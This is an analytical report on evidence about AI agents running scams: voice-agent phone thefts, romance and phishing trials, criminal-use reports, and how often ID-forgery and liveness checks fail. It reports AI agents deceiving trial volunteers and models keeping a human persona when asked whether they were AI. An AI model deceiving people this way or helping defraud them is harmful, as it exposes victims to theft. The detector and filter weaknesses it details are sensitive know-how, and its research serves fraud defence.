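In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether an AI agent could carry out an entire phone scam, including the theft. They connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a web browser and had it phone a researcher playing a victim who believed whatever it said. The agent had to get a password or a one-time passcode, log into a real website and complete the theft during the call. They ran five scams five times each, and nine of the 25 runs succeeded.

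The researchers calculated costs from successful calls only. The last column below adds a simple correction that assumes a failed call costs as much as a successful one.

| Scam | Successes, of 5 | Cost of a successful call | Cost per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | $0.28 | $0.47 |
| Moving cryptocurrency out of a wallet | 2 | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | $0.19 | $0.48 |
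| Posing as a tax official to get a gift card | 1 | $0.17 | $0.85 |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 | $2.51 | $12.55 |

The successful bank transfer took 26 actions in just over three minutes, and most of its cost came from feeding the bank's long web pages into the model. At $10 an hour, three minutes of a person's time costs about 51 cents, so the agent cost five times as much, even before counting its failures. On the other four scams it was cheaper than a person, but in two of them only by two or three cents. This fits what compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues at around the same time, that trafficked labour still cost less than access to the models.

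Fang and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound. Many failures came from misheard usernames and passwords, and others from the difficulty of the bank's website. The researchers expected better models and browsing tools to reduce both kinds of failure. They did not test persuasion. According to Squire, another researcher has since built an agent that conducts full scam calls, and the hacking conference DEF CON now regularly runs an AI version of its phone-deception contest.

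The nearest recent equivalent, *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026), uses text. The researchers had agents try to run a romance scam from beginning to end in a synthetic online world with a dating site, a social network and webmail. They gave 19 models ten attempts each and counted a run as complete if the agent emailed the target to ask for a bank transfer, with payment details (EconoTimes, *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests*, 2026). Twenty-one runs (11%) were complete, all with open models, which anyone can download and run. A complete run cost about 20 cents in model use. The researchers conclude that the smallest models couldn't run the scam, that the safeguards of the leading models held, and that medium-sized open models would cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

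Some of the safeguards that held here came from the same companies whose models sold nonexistent furniture for Squire. The most likely explanation is that a romance ending in a request for a bank transfer is easy to recognise as a scam, whereas many honest sellers charge for delivery. If so, developers' safeguards will push fraudsters who use the leading models towards small, ordinary-looking scams, and those who want to run romance scams towards open models.

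The 90% saving is less certain because Francis and colleagues programmed the targets to comply, so the agents never had to spend weeks winning anyone over. If a real courtship needed fifty times as much text and the cost rose in proportion, the model would cost about $10 per target. Compound workers manage dozens of conversations at once. If a worker cost a gang $500 a month and kept 30 conversations going, each conversation would cost about $17 a month. Both figures are guesses, but they imply a saving of around 40% on a courtship that lasts a month. The saving could still be 90% for faster scams or as models get cheaper, and the insiders' reason for avoiding automation quite likely no longer holds.

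### A week of messages with real people

Gressel and colleagues had people exchange messages for a week with an agent they believed to be human, a test that simulated victims can't provide. Their interviews explain why they chose the trust-building stage. Low-level workers handle it, and they face violence if they miss their quotas. Their training covers how to give a target "emotional value". One trafficking survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask detailed questions about it. Managers already split the job into scripted pieces with a handover at the end, so a gang could give one piece to a model without reorganising the rest. Software teams in the compounds are also exploring this.

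Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers for the trial, mostly through one university. Four were in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22 from 12 countries. Each volunteer agreed to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days, as part of a study of how people form relationships online. One stranger was a person with six hours' training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a seven-day plan drawn from real scam playbooks, kept the relationship platonic, and on the last day asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

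The volunteers then filled in standard questionnaires about trust. They trusted the agent more than the human overall, and a gap at least this large would turn up less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.007). The agent's advantage was clearest on emotional trust and on feeling connected. It also scored higher on reliability and on trust in online communication, but those gaps could more easily be due to chance. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent. One described it as a very good listener, and another called the conversations "almost addictive".

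Of the 22 volunteers, 46% installed the app the agent recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended, or about ten people against four. This is the result that matters most for fraud, but the evidence for a real difference is weaker than the percentages suggest. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The apps also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game and the agent a productivity tool, so some of the gap may come from which app people preferred.

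It's also unclear how the human partners compare with professional scammers. They were university recruits who did this as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the recruits lacked the months of practice and the desperation of forced workers, and that real syndicates would probably do better. A cautious reading is that an agent built on models now well over a year old could build trust about as well as a briefly trained person, which would be good enough for a gang deciding whether to replace its chat workers.

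When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, which is plausible, since some volunteers had voiced suspicions during the week and accepted the agent's excuses. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers had noticed real differences even if they hadn't acted on them. Some people who have heard that romance scammers use AI might act on the same clues sooner. Asking a partner outright whether it is an AI wouldn't help them much. Gressel and colleagues put five versions of that question to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 20 times each, and the models kept up the human persona every time.

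Automatic filters did no better. The researchers tested three companies' moderation tools on several kinds of synthetic dialogue, with 250 of each. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, flagged 97.6% of tax scams and 75.6% of e-commerce scams. None of the tools correctly identified any romance-baiting dialogues, and the few flags they raised on these dialogues were false alarms, such as a friendly joke that OpenAI's tool classified as harassment. At this stage of the scam the messages are kind and supportive, and the harm comes weeks later, perhaps from a different person. Gressel and colleagues suggest that filters should check whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money.

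### Phishing emails sent to volunteers

Phishing emails try to get the reader to click a malicious link or give away a password. Researchers can test them on people more easily than romance scams, because a trial needs only one email and a record of whether the reader clicked. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, who put the cost of an automated personal email at about four cents, divided 101 participants into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary, unpersonalised emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked.

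At $10 an hour, the 34 minutes of human work behind each expert email cost about $10.50 per click, compared with 7 cents for the automated version. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the true click rate for automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%. Even at 35%, a click would cost about 11 cents. The trial is therefore too small to settle whether models write better emails than experts, but it leaves little doubt that automated emails are cheaper.

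That study dates from 2024, and later models may well write more persuasive emails. In a more recent trial by Heiding and Lermen, which Mai and colleagues cite, AI-written phishing deceived 11% of senior volunteers. The two trials used different emails and recruited different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The 11% may be the more useful number for cost models, because older people are a common target of fraud. It is about 180 times the break-even rate of 0.06% in the furniture example, though not everyone who clicks will go on to pay.

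### Losses, banks and scale

None of these experiments measures a real loss. Squire's buyers paid by writing a marker in the chat, OpenAI's targets gave up imaginary money, and Gressel and colleagues' volunteers installed an app. Fang and colleagues moved real money, but the victim was a researcher playing along. Some people who would install an app for a new friend would not send that friend $5,000, and nobody knows how many. The size of the loss also depends on the final stage of a romance scam, in which experienced criminals extract repeated payments, and ethics boards would be very unlikely to let researchers imitate it.

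The simulations also leave out banks. Money moves as soon as the target agrees, whereas a bank may warn the customer, delay or block a real payment, or phone to check it. Fang and colleagues' agent did complete a transfer through Bank of America. They attribute the failed attempts to website errors and don't mention the bank intervening, but five attempts are too few to show how often it would. Human scammers often coach victims on what to tell the bank, and these experiments didn't test whether an agent would do the same. It might be good at coaching because it is available at any hour, or it might refuse.

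Scale is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. A gang that makes 100,000 approaches has to keep its profiles running while users report them and platforms delete them, and the public gradually learns to recognise the story. According to EconoTimes, Francis and colleagues propose testing account bans, longer conversations, less compliant targets and teams of humans and agents next. The response rates that matter are so low that they would be hard to measure even in a good trial with real people. At the furniture scam's break-even rate of 0.06%, researchers would have to approach about 5,000 unsuspecting people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one payment. A gang could approach the same number for $75, at 1.5 cents a conversation.

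## Reports of criminals using AI in distributed scams

Experiments show that models can do much of a scammer's work. It is harder to find out whether criminals have delegated that work to models, because nobody observes a whole scam. Card networks see the payment but not the conversation that led to it. Police hear from the victims who come forward, few of whom can tell whether software wrote the messages. AI laboratories can read what criminals ask of their models and ban the accounts, but they rarely learn whether anyone paid. They also can't see gangs that run open models on their own computers, and only open models completed the romance scam in Francis and colleagues' test.

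### The autonomous cases

In its press release, INTERPOL credited agents with running whole fraud campaigns but gave no example. The report behind it, *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), has one in a footnote that cites an August 2025 threat report by the AI laboratory Anthropic. INTERPOL lists the steps as scouting victims, harvesting credentials, breaking into systems, picking out valuable data, calculating a ransom from the victim's finances and writing an alarming ransom note.

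That case was data extortion, in which a criminal steals an organisation's files and demands money. Because the victim knows it is paying a criminal, the case is weak evidence about scams that depend on winning someone's trust, however independently the agent worked. It is also unsurprising that agents got further with break-ins, since an agent can tell immediately whether a stolen password works, whereas a romance-scam target may take two days to reply and never explain why they have lost interest.

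The strongest example in Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report*, which covers 2025, also comes from Anthropic. In November 2025 the company disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated mostly by an autonomous AI system. Around the same time, Recorded Future's analysts saw someone try to buy access to the same AI service fraudulently. They present the two events as a sign that hacking and fraud are converging, though timing is the only link they describe. The attempted purchase is more interesting as evidence about costs, since a gang that buys model access with stolen cards could pay even less than the 1.5 cents per conversation in Squire's test.

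INTERPOL, whose data come from its member countries, counted 54% more fraud-related notices and diffusions (alerts that police forces circulate to each other) in 2025 than in 2024. It also supported more than 1,500 cross-border cases with $1.1 billion in reported losses. It did not break these figures down by whether the criminals used AI. Where INTERPOL does describe AI in scams against individuals, criminals mostly use it to make fake material, such as pictures of a "kidnapped" relative or explicit images for blackmail. People still seem to conduct the conversations with victims. Trafficked workers told investigators that they were instructed to switch to sexual blackmail when an investment pitch failed.

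In a separate report on Africa, INTERPOL attributes a rise in cybercrime losses from $192 million to $484 million mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen credentials and automated social engineering. Those causes could cover nearly any online fraud, so the rise doesn't show how much AI contributed.

### Why "4.5 times more profitable" is misleading

INTERPOL also estimates that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud. The figure comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells fraud-prevention tools. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to a US Senate committee on the company's behalf, explains the figure. Chainalysis compared scams whose wallets had paid Chinese sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models with scams that had no visible payments of this kind. The last row of the table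 is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Paid AI sellers | No visible payment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
| Revenue per transfer (rough) | $138 | $133 | 1.04 |

These figures are takings. Chainalysis did not subtract what the gangs spent on staff, launderers or AI tools, so INTERPOL was wrong to use the word "profitable". The last row is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the scams that bought AI tools received many more payments of about the same size. Burns Koven argues that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. Managing more victims at once fits the numbers and is what a distributed scam would look like, but a gang with nine times as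 many workers would also fit them.

Two other comparisons in the same testimony make the second reading more likely. Scams that bought phishing kits (ready-made fake websites) were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A batch of old Facebook profiles is very unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 238. Large, organised gangs buy supplies and small ones often don't, so scams with any recorded purchase will tend to be the ones run by large gangs.

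The comparison group also contains AI users. Gressel and colleagues found that ChatGPT was already in routine use in the compounds, and a gang that pays for a subscription with an ordinary card would count as having no link to an AI seller. This could make the benefit of AI look smaller than it is, while the difference in gang size makes it look larger. The 4.5 figure reflects both effects, and they can't be separated from that figure alone.

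The number comes from one vendor's comparison of crypto wallets, but other outlets have since made it look better supported than it is. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* (2026) describes it as something that "investigators believe". *The war arrived on schedule*, published by the fraud-detection company BioCatch, presents it as INTERPOL's independent confirmation of BioCatch's own forecasts.

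BioCatch also surveyed 1,440 fraud and compliance professionals, and 80% of their organisations reported an attack by an AI agent, according to Fintech News Singapore (2026). The survey is better evidence that banks are worried about agents than that attacks by agents are common, because an organisation could report an attack after a single suspected case. A bank that sees a suspicious login or payment will also struggle to tell an agent from a simple script, or from a person pasting in a chatbot's replies.

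### The 1,900% rise in sales of AI scam services

Chainalysis is also the source of a widely repeated figure about the market for AI scam tools. Crowdfund Insider's *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Reportedly Surged in 2024* (2025) reports that sellers' revenue rose 1,900% from 2021, to $18 million in 2024. That is a 20-fold increase, so revenue in 2021 was about $900,000.

The count's starting point makes the growth look dramatic. The sellers traded on illicit marketplaces such as Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language site where scammers buy tools and laundering services. Burns Koven dates Huione's central role in laundering scam money to around 2022, so the count starts just before the marketplace became important. Some of the growth would have happened even if scammers' demand for AI had stayed the same.

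Scam operators took in more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, so spending on these AI sellers came to at most 0.15% of that. According to Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Huione and its vendors have processed more than $70 billion since 2021. In the report's analysis of the scam economy, AI sellers were among the businesses with the fewest transfers.

Low sales don't prove low use, however. $18 million would buy 1.2 billion model conversations at 1.5 cents each, and the workers in Gressel and colleagues' interviews could get ChatGPT without a criminal middleman. The $18 million is probably a better measure of demand for face-swapping and other specialised tools than of how much scammers use AI to write messages. Reliable prices would help, but INTERPOL says only that kits of AI-generated faces, voices and biometric data sell at "affordable prices" and that criminal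 marketplaces offer chatbots for grooming victims, and it gives no sales figures for either.

*AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year* (Jakobson, 2025) reports another Chainalysis estimate, that 60% of the money sent to known scam wallets went to scammers who use AI, up from just over 20% in 2024. The title wrongly presents this tripled share of the money as a tripled number of scams. "Use AI" also covers anything from a deepfake to a fake trading site. Almost every large gang will soon meet that standard, so the share could approach 100% even if no autonomous agents run scams.

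### Phishing emails that "work 4.5 times better"

A second, unrelated figure of 4.5 concerns phishing. In its Digital Defense Report for 2025, Microsoft reported a 54% click rate for AI-automated phishing emails and called this a 4.5-fold increase. Standard attempts had a 12% click rate, according to PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*. Both percentages almost certainly come from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, a trial with 101 volunteers that reported the same numbers.

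In that trial, human experts did as well as the model, and the gap was between tailored emails and a generic one. PC Gamer's headline, which contrasts AI phishing with "human ones", is therefore wrong about the result.

The generic email was also an odd benchmark. Heiding and colleagues started with spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. Their volunteers had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click on a message that seemed tailored to them. The generic email's 12% click rate was three of about 25 people. If one more person had clicked, the ratio between the two click rates would have been 3.4, and if one fewer had, it would have been 6.8.

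The measured advantage of AI phishing depends on what it is compared with. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by GPT-4 got clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, compared with 19% to 28% for generic emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people had designed using a set of persuasion rules. GPT-4's click rate was therefore 1.1 to 2.3 times that of the generic emails, and roughly half that of the human-designed ones. Models have improved since, so these results are out of date as a measure of ability, but any such ratio still needs a stated baseline. On its summary page, Microsoft itself describes AI phishing as three times more effective, not 4.5 times.

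These experiments also left out most of the filtering that real emails face. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. With a filter that good, a 54% click rate on delivered emails would be about 1.5% of emails sent. The model flagged none of the legitimate emails, but the test included only 18, too few to show whether a bank or an email provider could tolerate its false-positive rate.

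### What payment networks can see

Visa identified nearly $1 billion in scam-related fraud attempts between July and December 2025, according to *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (American Banker, 2026), which covers Visa's Spring 2026 threats report. Visa did not report AI-related losses separately. *The new economics of fraud* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the same sum as "scam activity", so it isn't clear how much of it victims lost.

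Visa's executives say that AI has lowered the barrier to entry and lets fraudsters refine their tactics in near real time. These opinions are reasonable, but a card network can't check them against its own records, because a payment approved by a deceived customer looks the same whether a person or a model deceived them. A consultant at Datos Insights makes the stronger claim in American Banker's article, that agents can run the whole process without human help. Visa's most specific claim about speed, that some attacks now take minutes instead of days, is about ransomware, which again involves breaking into computers.

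Another Visa figure appears to count agents. According to *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker, malicious bot-initiated transactions rose 25% over six months in 2025, and 40% in the US. The article gives neither the number of transactions nor Visa's definition of "malicious". Better detection would also raise the count, even if attacks did not increase.

A bot is any program that acts automatically, and most of the work criminals give to bots needs no language model. In card testing, for example, criminals submit stolen card numbers to a shop's payment page to find out which still work. Recorded Future saw more than 27 million card records pass through testing services on Telegram in 2025. Bots also made 90% of the 15.9 billion account-creation attempts that Microsoft monitored. Visa's losses from enumeration, in which software guesses card details by trying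 many combinations, fell 16% in the second half of 2025, and fraud on tokenised cards also fell. A 25% rise in bot transactions can therefore coincide with falling losses, and it doesn't show how many of the bots were agents. The same article cites a 450% rise in dark-web discussion of exploiting AI agents, which doesn't measure how often criminals actually exploit them.

Recorded Future gathers its data from the places where criminals trade, and its counts are more concrete. In 2025 it identified more than 3,600 merchant accounts that took card payments for fake shops, spread across more than 40 countries and 230 acquirers, the firms that process payments for merchants. The size of the increase is less certain, because the report gives it as 2.5-fold in one place and more than fourfold in another. The fake shops are a distributed scam, since they take small payments through thousands of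 accounts and use advertising algorithms to find victims.

There is little evidence that AI ran any part of these scams. Recorded Future describes one operation that used an AI marketing platform to write phishing messages and choose targets. In April 2025, a criminal who goes by "d0ctrine" published a description of how shopping agents might be abused, and in November a tutorial on building phishing pages with autonomous agents appeared on Telegram. In the tutorial, the agent builds the website, and Recorded Future's description doesn't suggest that it would also talk to the victims. These are good early signs of interest, but they don't show how many people followed the instructions or made any money.

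### Workers in the compounds

INTERPOL still estimates that hundreds of thousands of people are in scam centres, though gangs should need fewer chat workers if models were replacing them. The trafficked workers came from nearly 80 nationalities by late 2025, up from 66 early that year, and new centres have appeared in the Middle East, West Africa and Central America. UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, describes an industry that relied on workers, many of them trafficked, in the first half of 2026.

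More nationalities don't necessarily mean more workers, and a growing industry could employ more people even while each did less of the chatting. Compounds also have a reason to keep captives whom a model could replace, because their families may pay for their release. Chainalysis traced a ransom paid for one captive at KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, to a wallet that also held scam proceeds.

The evidence so far suggests that models make each worker more productive. Insiders used ChatGPT daily, and in pilots one worker answered several victims at once. The $18 million in AI sales is also consistent with this. It comes to at most $90 per worker for a workforce of at least 200,000, though most of the tools probably went to a minority of gangs. The size of the gain is unknown because Chainalysis can count transfers per operation but not workers.

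The scale of the scams in these reports comes mostly from older kinds of automation. Burns Koven describes Lighthouse, a phishing kit with hundreds of website templates, whose users set up about 200,000 fraudulent sites in 20 days and drew in more than a million potential victims across at least 121 countries. Fraudsters reached this scale with templates and mass texting, so an agent that talks to victims would add something new mainly at the next stage, when victims reply with doubts.

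The reports contain clear cases of autonomous intrusion and many cases of people using AI to write, translate, make images or choose targets. INTERPOL and Recorded Future describe no payment scam in which an agent took a victim from first message to transfer. This is limited reassurance, because a competent agent would look like a person to the victim and the bank. Most of this evidence also dates from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then.

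After adjusting for trend and season, Chainalysis found that payments into romance-baiting scams have dropped notably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday since around 2022. Burns Koven uses this pattern to show that the gangs have ties to East and Southeast Asia. It also suggests that the scams slow down when staff are away, whereas AI agents could work through the holiday. The drop doesn't prove that people write the messages, because launderers and the senior people who extract the money also take holidays, and some victims may be celebrating. But if the drop shrinks in February 2027 while the scam compounds still close for the week, that would be the first sign in payment data that software had taken over the conversations.

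## Forgery tests and account-opening records on synthetic identities

A gang that uses software to talk to thousands of victims still needs somewhere to put their money, such as an account in the name of a person who doesn't exist. The gang can also borrow under such a synthetic identity without having to persuade a victim, so cheaper conversation does little for that kind of fraud. A drop in the price of forged documents might help more, because the gang first has to get the invented person past a bank's account-opening check.

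### How an invented person earns money

The criminal starts by combining real details from several people. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) gives the example of one person's licence number, another's bank account number and a child's Social Security number. Children's numbers are attractive because years can pass before anyone checks their credit records. Stolen numbers are plentiful. TransUnion is a credit bureau, a company that records how people repay debts, and it also sells fraud tools. Its *H1 2026 Update* (2026) found that 78% of US data breaches in 2025 exposed full Social Security numbers, the highest share since its research began in 2020.

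The criminal then builds up the identity's credit for a bust-out, the final round of borrowing before disappearing. Equifax Canada's *The Invisible Threat* (2026) calls this a "long con" that takes many months. The credit bureau Equifax put the average unpaid debt at about $13,000 per known synthetic identity when announcing a product to detect them. Some criminals then try to reuse the identity by disputing the unpaid debts as identity theft, a tactic known as credit washing. TransUnion's records show no surge in credit washing, since 13% of US credit-report disputes alleged fraud in both 2024 and 2025.

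An account that only receives stolen money needs no credit history, so it skips the middle of this process and the opening check is almost the only obstacle. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* lists the steps that generative AI can automate, from producing documents to making the small transactions that mature an account. The table compares those steps with what still takes time or real data.

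| Step | What models make cheaper | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the person | Combining leaked details into a plausible life | A real identity number whose owner isn't using it for credit |
| Passing the opening check | Document images, faces and application forms | Agreement with outside records |
| Building a credit record | Routine purchases and repayments on many accounts | Months of waiting, and money to repay with |
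| Borrowing | Very little | A lender willing to raise the limit |

An agent can wait six months as easily as a person can, and it can do so with a thousand synthetic identities at once. But each identity ties up some money and gives the lender six months to notice something odd.

### A test of image models as forgers

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested publicly available image models without extra training. The models had to create a whole document from a written description, place a clean template in a realistic photograph, swap the portrait, and add lines of text. Vinogradov then inspected the results as a forensic examiner would, looking for traces of real printing and engraving.

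Documents that the models made from scratch had garbled text and looked too clean, and several models put bears on Californian driving licences. When the models placed a template in a photograph, they redrew the security patterns more smoothly and got the card's size wrong. When they replaced a portrait, they changed the texture of the whole card, and their imitations of laser engraving looked like grey digital photos. Vinogradov concluded that the models can copy a document's general appearance but not its material detail, so they pose a limited threat wherever a check covers texture.

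That is one person's judgement of selected examples, with no counts and no test against a bank's software. The standard is also higher than a fraudster has to meet, because a bank that accepts a blurry phone photo loses most of the detail that exposed these forgeries. Vinogradov acknowledges this and cites cases in which manipulated documents passed real account-opening checks. The test probably understates the danger at careless banks, and image models have had most of a year to improve since.

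Criminals didn't need to wait for better models to get cheap forgeries. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a July survey of research on document attacks, describes an underground site called OnlyFake that sold fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. Das and colleagues call these documents AI-generated, but Vinogradov thinks the site probably filled in ready-made templates and used AI only for details such as portraits. He also finds traces of ordinary editing software in images from a similar service, VerifTools. If Vinogradov is right, image models contributed little to the $15 forgeries. That price is about 0.1% of the $13,000 a criminal might eventually borrow with a fake identity.

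### How often the checks fail

Das and colleagues also tested nine publicly available detectors on 696 images. To make the 560 images of forgeries, they used generative editing to replace the faces and text on 140 cards, printed the cards on plastic, and photographed each with four devices. The other 136 images showed genuine documents.

At their default settings, the detectors missed between 24% and 37% of the forgeries. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 37% and rejected 6% of the genuine documents. One specialised detector missed 32% of the forgeries and rejected 82% of the genuine documents. At settings strict enough to let through only 1% of forgeries, every detector rejected more than 70% of genuine documents.

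This is weak evidence about the software banks buy, because the general-purpose models worked from a prompt alone and the specialised ones had trained on public datasets that were mostly mock-ups. According to the survey, detectors trained on companies' private data do far better in competitions. The survey also cites a study of 20,448 real Canadian IDs in which a new method found 276 physical forgeries, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. The new method may have missed forgeries that the existing detectors caught, so their true miss rate is probably below the 80% these numbers suggest, but it clearly isn't small.

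Image models forge some scripts much better than others. In 200 attempts to insert text on identity cards, a model reproduced English correctly 98% of the time, Chinese 12% and Bengali 6%. A bank can look for malformed letters on Bengali cards, but that check would be little use on British or American licences.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial ID validation products on Maryland and California documents and on forgeries supplied by its investigators. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports the results for seven products. Five accepted too many forgeries to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents. The most convenient product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and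 still accepted over 10% of the forgeries. The article doesn't attribute the forgeries to AI, so some of these products may also be weak against forgeries made without it.

Liveness tests, which check that the camera is looking at a living person and not a photo or a mask, did better. Some ask the user to move and others work from a selfie alone. The same programme tested 18 of these systems, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Only one of the 12 selfie-only systems met the standard for stopping attacks, letting 1.7% through. Of the systems that ask for movement, one stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, and another let 3.3% of attacks through and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. In an earlier round, Biometric Update reported a median error of 2% on screen and printout attacks, but 88% for the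 worst system.

Those figures cover fakes held up to a camera. In an injection attack, the criminal feeds a fake image or video directly into the bank's system, so there is no screen glare or paper texture to detect. A liveness test also shows only that a live person is present, so a fraudster whose own photo is on the forged licence can pass it without faking a face, though banks can easily link identities that share the same face.

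Checks against outside records rely on evidence that is harder to fake. The Boston Fed points out that real people have old email addresses, long credit histories and utility bills, while invented people have shallow records. With the applicant's consent, US lenders can also ask the Social Security Administration whether a name, birth date and number belong together. This exposes an invented adult with a child's number, even if the licence looks real. A drawback of judging people by their records is that immigrants and first-time borrowers also have shallow ones, as Equifax Canada warns. Checks against outside records probably matter most against synthetic identities, but neither source gives an error rate.

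### British cases and card losses

Cifas is a non-profit that runs Britain's National Fraud Database, to which banks, retailers and phone companies report fraud. Its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026. Nearly 130,000 of them were identity fraud, up 9% on a year earlier. *Cifas analysis shows UK needs better detection for record identity fraud* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the 59% share as the highest yet. The 9% growth implies that identity fraud made up about 55% of the 217,000 cases in the first half of 2025 and that other cases have since fallen by roughly 8%, which partly explains the rise in share.

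Most of this has little to do with invented people, since Cifas defines identity fraud as stealing and using a real person's details. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that impersonation using the victim's real address rose 12%, while "false identity" filings, the category closest to synthetic identities, fell 35%. The Cifas press release omits both figures. A year earlier, Cifas' *AI fuels surge in identity fraud, as people sell their personal information* (2025) had warned that criminals were using AI to create fake identities and beat verification "with alarming accuracy". Cifas still reports growing concern about synthetic identities in 2026. The filings don't support that concern, though it may be justified, since banks can only report the false identities they notice.

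By contrast, Experian, a credit bureau that sells fraud tools, found that synthetic or AI-generated identities make up 42% of cases, according to Credit Connect's *Identity fraud rises by 9%*. That category could include a stolen identity with an AI-made photo, which Cifas would presumably count as impersonation.

Identity-fraud losses on British cards, by contrast, fell 12% in 2025, from £61.5 million to £54 million, according to FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics*. The 2025 total was about 9% of all card fraud losses. FICO, which sells fraud detection as well as credit scores, attributes the fall to better prevention.

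FICO and Cifas seem to disagree partly because their figures cover different years. The fall in card fraud losses that FICO reports was in 2025, when Cifas' identity-fraud cases also fell, by 3%, according to Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025*. Cifas' 9% rise came in 2026, and FICO gives no losses for that year. FICO also counts only cards, while Cifas counts bank accounts, phone contracts and insurance as well.

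Even over the same period, cases can rise while losses fall, because a lender can file a case for an application it turned down. If fraudulent applications rose by 9% but the share that succeeded dropped from 10% to 8%, losses would fall by about 13%, assuming the same average loss per success. On that reading, criminals are applying more often but a larger share of their applications fail, as would happen if applications cost little to submit and lenders' checks worked reasonably well.

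### Fraud recorded as bad debt

A person whose identity is stolen complains when a stranger's debt appears on their credit file, but an invented identity has no such victim. When the repayments stop, the default looks the same as that of a real customer who has run out of money, so the lender may write off the loan as bad debt without recording a fraud.

Celent, a research firm, says that fraud losses are included in credit losses that appear long after the fraudster has the money. *Lenders Are Losing the War Against Fraud*, from The Credit Union Connection, reports that 93% of the 115 US lenders Celent surveyed said fraud contributes to their credit losses. The 93% doesn't measure how much of the bad debt is fraud. Zest AI, a vendor, commissioned the study.

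About 750 synthetic identities misfiled as ordinary defaulters would cancel the whole £7.5 million fall in British losses, if each cost lenders Equifax's US average of $13,000, or roughly £10,000. The 2025 losses also mostly reflect identities that criminals set up with older tools, because someone who used a better forgery to open a card account in late 2025 may not have disappeared with the money yet.

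### American lenders' records

US credit bureaus have records from many lenders, which gives them a better chance of spotting invented people. TransUnion estimates that the credit synthetic identities could draw on across car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans rose from $2.0 billion at the end of 2021 to $3.1 billion at the end of 2024, then fell 16% to $2.6 billion at the end of 2025. These are potential losses, and the company revises them. FF News' *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* gives $3.3 billion for 2024, but the $0.2 billion difference is smaller than the 2025 fall.

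*What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026), from SentiLink, another seller of fraud tools, covers account applications in the first half of the year. The share SentiLink classed as synthetic fell from a year earlier but stayed within the 0.5% to 0.9% range of all its previous reports, or roughly 850,000 to 1.5 million suspect applications in six months. Identity theft fell during the half but was still higher than in any earlier report. Britain's filings also lean towards theft of real people's identities. One plausible reason is that a complete stolen identity matches official records, while an invented one often doesn't.

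The alarming figures on synthetic identities mostly measure something other than forgery or account opening. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026) draws on 116 billion online transactions worldwide. Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8X in 2025* gives the report's most striking result, an eightfold rise in one year to 11% of reported fraud, which implies a share under 2% the year before. Some of that jump may be real growth outside the US, particularly in Latin America, and some may come from companies relabeling cases they used to classify differently. The Federal Reserve repeats the eightfold figure without discussing either explanation.

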